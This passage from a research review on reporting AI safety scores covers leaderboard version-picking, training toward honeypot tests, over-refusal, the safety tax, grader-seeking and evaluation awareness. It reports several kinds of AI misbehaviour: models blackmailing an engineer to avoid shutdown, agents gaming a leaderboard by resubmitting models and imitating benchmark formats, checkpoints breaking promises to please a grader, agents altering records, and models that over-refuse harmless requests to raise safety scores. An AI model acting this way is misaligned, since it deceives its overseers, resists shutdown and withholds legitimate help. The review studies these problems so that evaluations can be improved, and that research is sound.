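The best-documented case of choosing among model versions comes from Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by users' votes in head-to-head contests. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) combined records of about two million contests with data scraped from the site. They found that some developers tested several unreleased versions of a model and made only one score public. Meta tested 27 private versions on the main leaderboard shortly before it released Llama 4, and 16 more on the vision leaderboard. Google tested ten on the main leaderboard, and academic laboratories tested none.

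The size of the advantage is disputed. Singh and colleagues simulated it, but their paper gives the gain as about 100 points for ten versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 versions in another. LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the figure depends entirely on how much the simulated versions differ, which the researchers had set arbitrarily. LMArena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which shrinks to zero as new votes come in. LMArena has a stake in the answer, and so do several of the researchers, who worked for Cohere, a competitor on the leaderboard.

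Singh and colleagues also submitted two identical copies of a model. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models between them. LMArena answers that the two margins of error overlap, so the gap is ordinary noise. That is correct, but a developer who publishes the best of many scores benefits from this noise. The margins were about ±21 points, which implies a standard error of about 11. If the errors were independent, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 20 points too high on average.

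In practice, the versions differ, and some may really be better. Two variants of another Cohere model scored 1097 and 1059. LMArena argues that it is useful for developers to find their best model this way, and users may well benefit. But the published score combines the model's quality with the luck that helped it win. A second round of voting on the chosen version would separate the two. The site's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (last updated in April 2026), moves toward this. Developers can still test several versions privately, but the score of the one they release stays "preliminary" until enough people have cast new votes.

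Luck helps the best of 27 versions less when the versions are similar. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, calculate that the best of 27 related versions needs as large a lead as the best of 5 to 19 independent ones, depending on how correlated the related versions are. When they applied their method to Hugging Face's original leaderboard, they found that at a correlation of 0.56, the top model's lead would still be convincing if its developer had secretly tried 17 versions, but not if it had tried 27.

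Most leads on that leaderboard were too small for hidden selection to matter. Yang and Chen compared 394 pairs of adjacently ranked models, and in 391 of them the lead could not be distinguished from noise even if the developer had tested only one version.

They also found that a short test can contribute most of the noise in an average score. For one family of models, they averaged scores on MMLU, which has 14,042 questions, and a mathematics test, which has 1,319. The mathematics test accounted for 91% of the noise when they treated each question as independent. A composite that gives a short safety test the same weight as a long capability test could have the same problem, and picking the best of several versions would then mostly reward luck on the safety test.

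Both leaderboards mainly measure capability or what people like, and there appears to be no study of how many versions developers try on safety tests before a release. Picking the best-scoring of several versions inflates a safety score in the same way, but there are no new votes to correct it. HarmBench uses the same 400 requests every time, so a version that did well partly by luck keeps its advantage until someone tests it on different requests.

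### Registering outcomes in advance

Medicine has dealt with this problem for longer. A clinical trial can measure many outcomes, such as deaths, heart attacks and blood pressure. If a drug does nothing and researchers test 20 independent outcomes, there is a 64% chance that at least one will pass the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. Since 2005, leading medical journals have therefore required researchers to register a trial, including its main outcome, before they enrol patients.

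In 2015, Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin examined 55 large heart-disease trials funded by the US government. Of the 30 published before 2000, when a public trial registry opened, 17 found a significant benefit on the main outcome. Only 2 of the 25 later trials did. Other research practices changed over the same period, so registration may not explain the whole drop.

Registering outcomes in advance doesn't ensure that researchers report them, however. In the COMPare project, Ben Goldacre and colleagues at Oxford compared the planned and reported outcomes of all 67 trials that five leading journals published over six weeks in late 2015. In 58 of the trials, they found discrepancies that called for a correction letter. On average, the articles correctly reported 76% of the planned main outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones, and added about five new outcomes without saying that they were new.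 The journals published only 23 of the 58 letters.

This practice, known as outcome switching, needn't involve deceit. McCaslin and colleagues cite a much worse case, in which the drug company Merck deliberately obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx. A registry can help outsiders notice both, because they can see what is missing without having to prove why it was left out.

AI researchers can register their tests too. Gringras registered hypotheses and methods before collecting data, then published a log of changes, including an extra model and a different statistical method. Gringras also found that the original "flattery" questions tested factual knowledge, and replaced them in an addendum. Readers can judge these changes because the original plan is public. Gringras describes such registration as "virtually non-existent" in AI safety evaluation.

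Safety testing differs from medical trials in several ways. Researchers can't see a trial's outcome until they have treated the patients, whereas a developer may have run a public benchmark on dozens of model versions before registering anything. Registration would then prove little unless someone else kept the questions private. A trial also usually tests one treatment for one condition, so its researchers can name a main outcome, but a safety report covers many hazards, some of which testers discover only by exploring. A rule that discouraged unplanned findings would do harm, so it would be better to publish them labeled as unplanned.

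Outsiders can run a public benchmark on a released model for far less than it costs to repeat a drug trial. They can therefore add some of the scores missing from a developer's table, but not scores on private tests or scores for versions of the model without safeguards.

### Saturated and retired tests

A test can also disappear from a report for reasons unrelated to the latest model's performance. Dehghani and colleagues describe a typical life cycle in which a benchmark attracts users and matures once people consider the task solved, and then a harder version often replaces it.

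Choosing which tests to report has less effect when the tests are saturated. If two models each have a true pass rate of 97% on a 400-request test, the difference between their measured scores has a standard deviation of only about 1.2 points. Reporting only the three best results from ten such tests would show an average gain of about 1.3 points.

Dropping a benchmark is honest if the decision doesn't depend on the result. Desai and colleagues compared 56 benchmarks and set aside four that didn't distinguish between the models and four whose rankings depended on whether models followed a required answer format. They list all eight, so readers can disagree with the decision.

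Dropping a benchmark for a valid reason can still leave readers misinformed. Suppose a model's pass rate on a saturated refusal test falls from 98% to 91%, and the developer omits the test from that release's report because it is out of date. Readers then miss a seven-point fall on a test that nearly every other model passes, which matters even if the test is out of date. The developer could avoid this by announcing the test's retirement before testing the new model, or by reporting the old test one last time beside its replacement.

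## What experiments show about training toward a safety score

Training can raise a model's safety score by changing the model, not just which results are published, but the improvement may not carry over to other safety tests. To check whether it does, researchers train a model to do better on one safety test and then give it others that the training didn't target. Most of these experiments compare a model with its own earlier version, so they avoid a weakness of the correlation studies, which compared models that differed in many ways at once.

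### Training on cases that resemble the test

In 2025, Anthropic reported that its own models and other companies' sometimes did serious harm in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to train this behaviour out of Claude Sonnet 4. They measured it with three "honeypots", tests that tempt a model to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

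Researchers first generated many dilemmas similar to those in the evaluation and trained the model on about 10,000 transcripts in which it resisted temptation. This helped surprisingly little. Training worked much better when the answers also included reasoning about the ethics of the situation. In a third dataset, a user faced the dilemma instead, and the model gave advice.

| Training data | Amount of text (tokens) | Misaligned actions on the honeypots |
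|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| Test-like dilemmas, good behaviour only | 30 million | 15% |
| Test-like dilemmas with ethical reasoning | 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, more of it | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

The models in the last two rows look equally good on the target test, but their results differ on a separate automated audit that covers a wider range of misbehaviour. On the audit, training on test-like dilemmas did not reduce misalignment, while the model trained on advice had the best overall result. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that training on test-like cases is risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much. They still think direct training is sensible for narrow problems, such as one particular jailbreak.

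Anthropic's products show a similar pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on such dilemmas, almost never resorted to blackmail in the tests. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic trained with the newer methods. The two models differ in other ways, so this is weaker evidence than the experiment.

The advice dataset worked mostly because of the quality of its answers, not because it was unlike the test. Claude drafted each answer and then rewrote it to fit Anthropic's constitution, the company's statement of how Claude should behave. Without the rewriting step, the misalignment rate was 19%, hardly better than with no extra training. The difference between the dataset and the honeypots matters because it meant the honeypots could still be used to check whether the training carried over.

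Kutasov and colleagues also trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although none of the stories was specifically about blackmail. In related runs, the benefit lasted through reinforcement learning, which scores the model's attempts with a grader and makes high-scoring behaviour more likely.

Principles don't always generalize, however. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train versions of gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model, on three kinds of written constitution. These versions answered at most 1.4% of the harmful requests in one test. On another test, a judge model found subtle misalignment in 15.0% to 40.5% of their answers, compared with 1.0% for the original model. The highest rate came from the constitution that grounded its rules in values. The judge found nothing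 egregious, and some of the flagged answers were merely politically sensitive, but a table with only the refusal score would not have shown the increase in flagged answers.

Models that do well on the blackmail tests can still fail in other ways. A later post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog reports a search of other simulated workplaces, which found agents that altered records, hid a code change or mislabelled a transcript. Nobody had measured those behaviours beforehand, so the finding doesn't show that training shifted the problem from blackmail to other kinds of misconduct.

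### Ten failures and a hidden benchmark

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, 2026) ran the most extensive test of transfer. They had AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 try to fix ten failures in open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. The failures included deception, flattery, jailbreaks, social bias and invented claims. For each failure, five agents proposed training methods, tested them in runs of about 30 minutes on one GPU, and shared a leaderboard.

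The scoring rule discouraged narrow gains. Three to five benchmarks measured each failure, and a method's score on each benchmark was the share of the gap to a perfect result that it closed. The agents had to raise the geometric mean of these shares. A method that closed 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third would have a plain average of 53% but a geometric mean of zero. The software also disqualified any method that clearly lowered results on MMLU, school mathematics or instruction-following.

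For each failure, Chen and colleagues hid one additional benchmark from the agents. The top method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark for all ten failures. The selected methods also did better on almost every failure in Petri, an auditing tool in which one model holds a conversation designed to provoke bad behaviour and another rates the result. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. Training toward safety scores can therefore also improve results on other safety tests.

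Scoring the agents on several benchmarks mattered a great deal. When Chen and colleagues scored one team on a single test of prompt injection (hostile instructions hidden in material the model reads), its best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that test. On two similar unseen tests, the method closed 2.0% of the gap on one and made the other 11.9% worse.

They repeated this with three jailbreak benchmarks, assigning eight agents to each. The typical agent's best method closed 69% of the gap on HarmBench, 24% on JailbreakBench and 79% on StrongREJECT. They then ran each team's winner on three unseen refusal tests, and the average change was within three percentage points of zero. A developer who trained in this way could truthfully report a large gain on HarmBench, but users could learn almost nothing from it about other attacks.

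Even with several benchmarks, the highest scores may add little. Chen and colleagues audited methods from different places on two of the leaderboards, and lower audit scores are safer:

| Method's place on the leaderboard | Deception audit | Prompt-injection audit |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Near the bottom | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| About the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
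| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Nearly all the benefit came from reaching the middle of the range of benchmark scores. One method near the bottom scored slightly above zero on the deception benchmark but made the model more deceptive in the audit. Goodhart's law would predict the lack of benefit beyond the middle, but the small models may also have reached the safest behaviour they can learn in half an hour of training. Four methods per failure are too few to distinguish between these explanations.

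A monitor also found the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted the same model hoping noise would raise its score, which one agent called "a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In ten, an agent built training data that imitated a benchmark's format. None of the cheating methods became a reported result, but one lucky resubmission reached a top three.

### Refusing more as a route to a higher score

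The easiest way to raise a refusal score is to refuse more often. In the jailbreak experiment, Chen and colleagues rejected methods that made the model decline too many harmless requests. One rejected model answered 6% of harmless requests, when the minimum for approval was 58%. The rejected methods closed 80.1% of the gap on HarmBench and 95.2% on StrongREJECT, compared with 28.6% and 43.1% for the accepted methods.

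The same thing happened on a wider set of behaviours. Twelve agents spent a week training GLM-4-32B, a larger open model, to do better on ten safety measures at once. The best version to pass every check scored 21.6 out of 100, and the best version overall scored 48.0 but failed the check for over-refusal. These are some of the shares of the gap that each closed:

| Safety measure | Best approved version | Version rejected for over-refusal |
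|---|---|---|
| Hateful or harassing content | 32.5% | 88.3% |
| Flattery or feeding delusions | 16.7% | 64.5% |
| Lying to the user | 22.9% | 48.6% |
| Help with harmful tasks | 9.4% | 43.2% |
| Child safety | 37.8% | 30.9% |

The rejected version scored better on nine of the ten measures, including flattery and deception, which seem to have little to do with refusal. It would rank far ahead on a scoreboard that showed all ten measures but not over-refusal. Adding more safety tests doesn't fix this if the same habit raises the score on nearly all of them.

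On a scale from 1 (no unjustified refusal) to 10 (flat refusal of a harmless request), the rejected version averaged 1.87 and the approved one 1.05. The rejection is debatable, since some operators might accept that increase in exchange for more than double the safety score. Chen and colleagues allowed no measurable increase, so their result shows the trade-off under a strict rule. They add that another method may improve safety without increasing unjustified refusals.

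These experiments help explain why Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that models which refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones. But the trade-off isn't fixed. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 reports high rates of harmless answers to single harmful requests and among the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model. With more data, and more computing than half an hour on one GPU, developers can apparently teach a model to distinguish many harmful requests from harmless ones.

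### The safety tax

Safety training can also reduce what a model is able to do. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, measured this loss in reasoning models. They took s1.1-32B, an open model of this kind, and trained it for five rounds on 1,000 harmful requests with safe answers. One dataset, DirectRefusal, had very short reasoning followed by a refusal. The other, SafeChain, had long reasoning. The reasoning scores came from lm-eval and average three tests of mathematics and science:

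| Version | Reasoning accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training (s1.1-32B) | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| s1.1-32B trained on DirectRefusal | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| s1.1-32B trained on SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |

DirectRefusal nearly eliminated harmful answers but left the model worse at reasoning than it was before its reasoning training. A composite score could hide this. If reasoning accuracy and the share of harmless answers were weighted equally, the DirectRefusal version would rank first of the four, with 65.8, but it would rank last if reasoning counted for 80%.

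The smaller loss with SafeChain is less certain. One of the three tests, AIME24, has only 30 problems, of which the model solved 12 before training and 9 after. Those three problems account for nearly half of the 7.1-point fall in the average. The DirectRefusal loss is much too large to be explained by a few problems, since accuracy on a 500-problem mathematics test fell from 91.6% to 48.8%. But the model may still have the underlying skill and have learned to cut its reasoning short, as in its training examples.

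The loss in capability also varied between models. Training on SafeChain lowered DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B's score on GPQA, the graduate-level science exam, by only one point. It lowered LIMO-32B's score by eight points and slightly increased that model's harmful answers. Huang and colleagues suspect that DeepSeek's model lost less because another DeepSeek model had written the SafeChain examples. *ThinkSafe* (2026) takes this idea further by having each model write its own safety examples, and reports favourable trade-offs on Qwen3 and DeepSeek models.

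Others adjust the training method. *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025) uses LoRA, which leaves the model's original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. With a plain refusal dataset, this made models about as safe as full training did and kept their reasoning close to the original level. According to the paper, this works because full training changes far more of the model than refusal requires. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes another method, which freezes the weights that matter most for reasoning.

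The dispute over whether some tax must remain is partly about definitions. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the tax as a loss that safety training "will inevitably" cause, and notes that the remedies it reviewed still left a slight one. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) defines it as the fall in a model's reasoning performance after safety training, or zero if performance doesn't fall. The second definition is more useful because it lets researchers determine by measurement whether any tax remains.

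Some safety training doesn't reduce capability. *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026) trained agents on tasks that limited what they were allowed to do. The starting model finished the task within the limits in 72.9% of attempts. Training that rewarded only finished work lowered this to 25.0%, while training that also subtracted a penalty for breaking limits raised it to 91.7%. The agents trained with the penalty also got more legitimate work done than the starting model. However, the researchers designed every task so that it could be finished within the limits, which real work doesn't guarantee.

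Findings also conflict on whether reasoning training makes models less safe. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, the share of harmful answers rose from 16.7% to 60.4% after reasoning training, but *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (2025) reports that models can gain reasoning ability without becoming less safe. The difference may come from the training method. Huang and colleagues' models learned by imitating worked solutions, whereas the later paper used reinforcement learning with answers that a program can check.

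Stanford HAI's 2026 AI Index concludes more broadly that techniques for improving one aspect of responsible AI "consistently degraded others". Its evidence for language models is thin. In one study it describes, Kemmerzell and Schreiner trained image classifiers on four sets of face images. Adding noise to protect privacy reduced fairness and explainability, and cut accuracy by up to 33 percentage points. But training on more varied images made the classifiers more robust, more accurate and easier to explain, with only small losses in privacy and fairness. No method improved everything, but these results hardly show consistent degradation.

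In another study, by Wasif and colleagues, several institutions trained a shared model without pooling their data. Stronger privacy protection lowered accuracy at detecting Alzheimer's disease by 14.8 points and did the most damage at hospitals with little data. Encryption kept the results fairer but needed two to three times the computing power. The index's one study of language models compares 11 already trained models, so it can't show that improving one quality worsened another.

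### Training toward a grader

A model can give the safe answer because it has learned what its developers want, or because it expects a grader to reward that answer. The two cases look identical as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to tell them apart. The study used checkpoints (saved copies of the model) from one reinforcement-learning run for OpenAI's o3. The run aimed to improve capability and included no safety training.

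The researchers made two versions of each checkpoint and trained them on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts. For one version, these described a grader that rewards finishing the task at any cost and an OpenAI leadership that demands honesty. For the other, the grader wanted honesty and the leadership wanted results. Each version then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, in a task that it could finish only by using the tool. This is how often each broke its promise:

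| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint followed the grader much more closely. If both checkpoints believed that the grader rewarded honesty, the late one would score as safer on a test of broken promises, with a rate of 9% against 24% for the earlier one. If both believed the opposite, the late one would score as far less safe. The safety score of such a model therefore depends heavily on what the model thinks the test rewards.

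A second test, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports, gave a similar result. So did tests of harmless coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. Across 14 coding tests, the late checkpoint sided with the grader more than the early one did, while the model's choices between users and OpenAI's leadership changed comparatively little. The trend was clear on some of these tests and mixed on others.

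Højmark and colleagues considered whether the change occurred because later checkpoints absorb the documents better, and found that neither this nor other alternative explanations accounted for it. But they studied a single training run, with no parallel run for comparison, and the checkpoints are not the version of o3 that OpenAI released. Safety training might reduce the tendency, or it might teach the model more about what graders reward, which would improve its test results without improving its motives.

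### When a model recognises a test

A model that acts to satisfy a grader can benefit from recognising when it is being tested. This recognition is called evaluation awareness, whether or not it changes the model's behaviour. The model may mention its suspicion in its written reasoning, which researchers call verbalised awareness, or may recognise the test without mentioning it.

*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) points out that asking the model afterwards doesn't reveal whether it recognised the test while answering the original question. The paper also cites evidence that knowledge about evaluations learned in training may make a model act more safely even when its reasoning contains no sign of awareness.

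*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes the evidence on behaviour as mixed. In one set of experiments it reviews, reasoning about being tested caused models to take fewer covert actions. Some of the apparent benefit of training against scheming may therefore have come from models recognising the test. Another study it cites found models more sensitive to safety evaluations than to capability evaluations. If that holds generally, running both kinds of test in one harness doesn't make the two scores equally trustworthy.

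Training also changes how often models mention being tested. The review reports that the open OLMo-3 models almost never did so before they were trained on example conversations. Such remarks became less common after training on preferred answers and more common again after reinforcement learning. Extending only the reinforcement learning stage roughly doubled their frequency. A model that makes fewer of these remarks may still recognise as many tests, because training may only have taught it not to mention them.

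In its June 2026 system cards, Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 did better than Sonnet 4.6 on most alignment measures, but also verbalised awareness of being tested significantly more than earlier models did. These results don't show how much of the improvement would remain if the model didn't suspect it was being tested. For Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic calls the rates of evaluation awareness and of reasoning about grading "significant, and not always verbalized".

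Monitoring a model's internal activity can catch some of what its reasoning omits. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that a monitor detected signs that Claude Opus 4.8 was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading. Most outsiders who run a safety benchmark on a commercial model can't do this monitoring because they see only the model's text.

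### Whether a scoreboard causes such training

Training can raise a safety score without improving the property it is meant to measure, at least in small open models and one older Claude model. These experiments don't test whether publishing safety scores in a shared table leads developers to train this way, because none varied who would see the scores or the reward for a good score.

Chen and colleagues came closest to testing the effect of competition, though by accident. In one run on flattery, they removed the agents' shared forum and leaderboard, and the best method closed 17.1% of the gap instead of 23.3%. But the forum also let agents copy each other's code, so the drop may have nothing to do with competition. Each condition was also run only once, and where runs were repeated, the results differed by more than this.

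Anthropic's decisions offer some evidence of why a developer might train toward a safety test, though this is only one company's account. Anthropic trained two released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, on dilemmas like those in its honeypot tests. Kutasov and colleagues present this as an attempt to fix a failure and don't mention any public ranking. They now value the honeypots partly because the rest of the training data is so unlike them, so the tests can be used to check whether an improvement generalises. A developer that trains on a test loses that information, so it has a reason to keep some tests out of training regardless of what a public ranking rewards.

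## What a disaggregated safety report would contain, and who could require it

A reader who sees only an average safety score can't tell whether it rose because the model became safer, the developer trained it to suit the test, or the developer left out the worst results. A disaggregated report makes the cause easier to identify because it gives results separately by hazard, condition and metric.

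### A specimen report

This sample report uses two invented models, Alder and Birch. Alder's developer announces a safety score of 94.7 out of 100 for Alder and 90.0 for Birch, a rival. Each score is a plain average of three tests. The full report has seven tests of 400 questions each. Its figures show the share of bad results, so lower is better, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. A positive capabilities correlation means that more capable models tend to do better on the test.

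| Test | Alder | Birch | In the announced score? | Capabilities correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers cyberattack requests (English, no jailbreak, safeguards on) | 1% (0–3) | 3% (2–5) | Yes | +0.3 |
| Answers cyberattack requests (English, jailbreak, safeguards on) | 3% (2–5) | 6% (4–9) | Yes | +0.1 |
| Answers cyberattack requests (Hindi, jailbreak, safeguards on) | 14% (11–18) | 7% (5–10) | No | +0.2 |
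| Answers cyberattack requests (English, jailbreak, safeguards off) | 41% (36–46) | 15% (12–19) | No | −0.2 |
| Answers biological-weapons requests (English, jailbreak, safeguards on) | 5% (3–8) | 1% (0–3) | No | 0.0 |
| Refuses harmless security questions | 24% (20–28) | 6% (4–9) | No | +0.1 |
| Gets truthfulness questions wrong | 12% (9–16) | 21% (17–25) | Yes | +0.8 |

Alder leads by 4.7 points on the announced score, and 3 of those points come from the truthfulness quiz. Quiz scores have a correlation of 0.8 with capability, so much of that lead may reflect general knowledge. Alder's leads on the two English cyberattack tests are only about twice their standard errors.

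Birch does better on all four tests that the announcement left out, by margins that chance wouldn't easily explain. An average of all seven tests would put Birch ahead, 91.6 to 85.7. But that average would also hide differences that matter to particular users. A company that serves English speakers and rarely gets security questions might reasonably prefer Alder, while one that serves Hindi speakers should be wary of it.

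The row for harmless questions shows that Alder refuses 24% of ordinary security questions, so it may answer so few harmful ones because it avoids the whole subject. This comparison works only if both sets of questions concern the same hazard, since a model can refuse too many questions about hacking and too few about biology.

Turning the safeguards off raises Alder's rate of harmful answers from 3% to 41%, and Birch's from 6% to 15%. Most of Alder's apparent safety comes from the filters around it. Those filters may be enough for customers of a hosted service, but they won't help if someone steals the model or finds a way past them.

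Testing every combination of conditions would be expensive. Twelve hazards in ten languages, under three attack conditions and with safeguards on and off, make 720 combinations. At 400 requests each, evaluators would have to collect and mark 288,000 responses for every model. Using 40 requests each would cut the total to 28,800, but a model that answered 2 of the 40 could have a true answer rate anywhere from about 1% to 17%.

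A sensible compromise is to test the most serious hazards thoroughly and take small samples elsewhere. Statistical models can then combine information across the samples. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) used this kind of statistical model to analyse 22 leading language models on three benchmarks, and found that it quantified uncertainty more efficiently than methods without regression. But the estimate for a combination with very few requests would depend heavily on the assumption that it resembles the others.

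### Information to publish beside the results

Readers need to know which model version the developer tested and when, along with the system prompt, reasoning mode, sampling settings, harness version and active safeguards. Gringras and Salahshoor found that only 18.4% of full-text papers evaluating language models give the evaluation date. They propose a 13-item checklist, VERSIO-AI, for reporting the model version and settings.

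A confidence interval also needs a label saying whether it covers only the questions tested or similar questions too. NIST's *New Report* announces a publication, AI 800-3, that separates accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on similar questions. Suppose a model always gives the same response to the same request, and it answers 12 of 400 harmful requests. Its rate on those 400 is exactly 3%, with no uncertainty, but its rate on similar requests could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 5%. The specimen gives the interval for similar requests, which matters more to someone who wants to know how the model will behave in use.

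Neither interval covers mistakes in marking. If a language model judged the answers, the report should include the model's instructions and how often it agreed with people. People may also disagree with one another. A benchmark developer told Li and colleagues that even clinical psychiatrists had struggled to agree on which answers about mental health were harmful. When agreement is low, a test can still be useful, but small differences between models mean less.

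The report should list every safety test that the developer ran on the model, including any it abandoned and why, and give the number of candidate versions the developer tried. It should also leave room to report problems that no planned test covered. Yu and colleagues found that 81% of 210 benchmarks test only known risks. Of the rest, 33 look for new forms of risks that people already expect, 5 draw on known machine-learning problems that safety tests usually overlook, and only 2 look for behaviour that nobody foresaw.

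Publishing more results gives a developer more to choose from when it writes the announcement. If a new model is exactly as safe as the old one, about 36 of 720 combinations will still show a significant difference at the 5% level, and about 18 of those will look like improvements. The developer should therefore name a few main measures before testing, as medical researchers do for trials, and report those results in the announcement however they turn out.

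Most readers won't study 720 results. *Evaluation Cards*, a reporting system by Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), deals with this by showing the same records in two ways. The default view explains in plain language what a test measures, its main caveat and who reported the score. A research view lists the settings, the missing information and any differences between reports. A safety report's short view could show the main results chosen in advance and the worst result for each serious hazard, with a link to the rest.

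Developers can publish all this without the test questions, which might otherwise end up in training data, but then outsiders can't judge the questions. One solution is for someone other than the developer to keep them. Defense One (2026) reports that NIST has set up a voluntary service that tests models on data developers don't see in advance. It starts with image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety, so it doesn't yet provide private tests of harmful requests, but the same arrangement could be used for them.

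### Adjusting for capability

The capabilities correlation describes a test, so it doesn't show whether a particular model is safer than its capability would predict. To find that out, an analyst can rank a group of models on safety and capability, fit a straight line that predicts safety rank from capability rank, and measure each model's distance from the line, called the residual. Wang and colleagues used residuals to compare pairs of measures, but an analyst can also use them to adjust a single score.

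Their published results for 18 models allow a worked example. The safety measure is balanced accuracy on R-Judge, the test of judging agents' records, and the capability measure is GPQA, the science exam. If there are no ties, the slope of the line equals the rank correlation, and with the few ties here both are about 0.57. The average rank is 9.5, so the expected safety rank is

9.5 + 0.57 × (capability rank − 9.5).

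In this table, rank 1 is best, and a positive residual means that a model did better than expected.

| Model | GPQA rank | R-Judge rank | Expected R-Judge rank | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nova-Lite | 13 | 2 | 11.5 | +9.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 5 | 1 | 7.0 | +6.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14 | 8 | 12.0 | +4.0 |
| o3-mini | 1 | 6.5 | 4.7 | −1.8 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 7 | 15 | 8.1 | −6.9 |

OpenAI's o3-mini did slightly better on R-Judge than GPT-4o-mini, with a balanced accuracy of 0.76 against 0.73. But o3-mini had the highest GPQA score of all 18 models and did worse on R-Judge than expected from that score, while GPT-4o-mini did better than expected. Adjusting for GPQA scores therefore reverses their order.

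The adjusted result helps show whether a developer has achieved something beyond general capability. It is the wrong figure for choosing a model to monitor agents, because the buyer needs the model that catches the most problems with the fewest false alarms, regardless of why it succeeds.

Adjusting scores for general ability can be misleading for hazardous capabilities. A model that knows exactly as much about making weapons as its general ability predicts has a residual of zero. It could still be the most dangerous model in the group, because an attacker benefits from what the model knows even if its general ability predicts that knowledge.

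Small residuals also mean very little. The typical distance from the line here is about 4.5 ranks, so only Nova-Lite stands out much. Ranks also distort the gaps between scores. DeepSeek-V3 leads Nova-Lite by 0.06 and several other neighbours differ by only 0.01, but each of these gaps counts as one rank. The line also depends on which models the analyst includes, and these 18 come from only eight developers.

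Richer developers may get too little credit for any extra safety work on their more capable models, because the line treats that work as an effect of capability. Comparing models from the same developer would help, but most developers have too few models for this.

Sometimes the adjustment hardly changes the ranking. For the same 18 models, for example, the rank correlation between GPQA and safety on AgentHarm, which measures how much harmful work an agent completes, is only about 0.11. Publishing both figures would let readers see this and, as long as the report states the settings for both, would discourage a developer from running the capability test under poor settings to make its adjusted score look better.

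### Weighting by how often requests occur

Pass-fail rates are the main or only metric in 79% of the 210 benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed, and they count every failure equally. Only 36 of the benchmarks distinguish levels of severity, and just 14 of those give a principled reason for the levels. A pass rate also doesn't reflect how often people make each kind of request, although a 5% failure rate matters more for a common request than for a rare one.

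Yu and colleagues propose multiplying the share of harmful requests that a model answers by the share of real queries that fall in that category:

estimated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence.

They apply this to Claude 3 Haiku, a 2024 model. The refusal rates come from a benchmark called AIR 2024, and the prevalence figures come from WildChat, a collection of about a million real chatbot conversations. Two of the four results in their main table don't follow from the formula. The last three columns here show harmful answers per 100,000 queries:

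| Category | Refusal rate in main table | Prevalence | Printed result | Result by the formula | Result with the appendix's refusal rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Violence and extremism | 80.6% | 0.79% | 1,150 | 153 | 120 |
| Sexual content | 84.8% | 5.93% | 120 | 901 | 1,150 |

The paper's appendix explains the discrepancy. It gives refusal rates of 84.8% for violence and 80.6% for sexual content, so the main table has swapped both the refusal rates and the results for the two categories. The corrected figures still support the general argument, because similar refusal rates lead to very different estimates. But the category with the highest estimated frequency is sexual content, not violence as the main text says.

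Yu and colleagues also write that this calculation preserves the ranking of models. It does so within one category, because it multiplies every model's failure rate by the same number, but adding up several categories can change the ranking. Claude 3 Opus refused an average of 85% of requests across the four categories, and Llama 3 8B refused 83%. When the categories are weighted by prevalence, however, Opus would give about 2,000 harmful answers per 100,000 queries and Llama about 1,370, because Opus refused fewer requests for sexual content.

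Sexual content accounts for 86% of the total weight in this example, so a prevalence-weighted average is mostly a score for sexual content. The formula also assumes that real queries on a subject resemble the benchmark's requests, although many real queries are probably milder. It gives almost no weight to rare requests that could cause a catastrophe, such as a competent request for help with a weapon.

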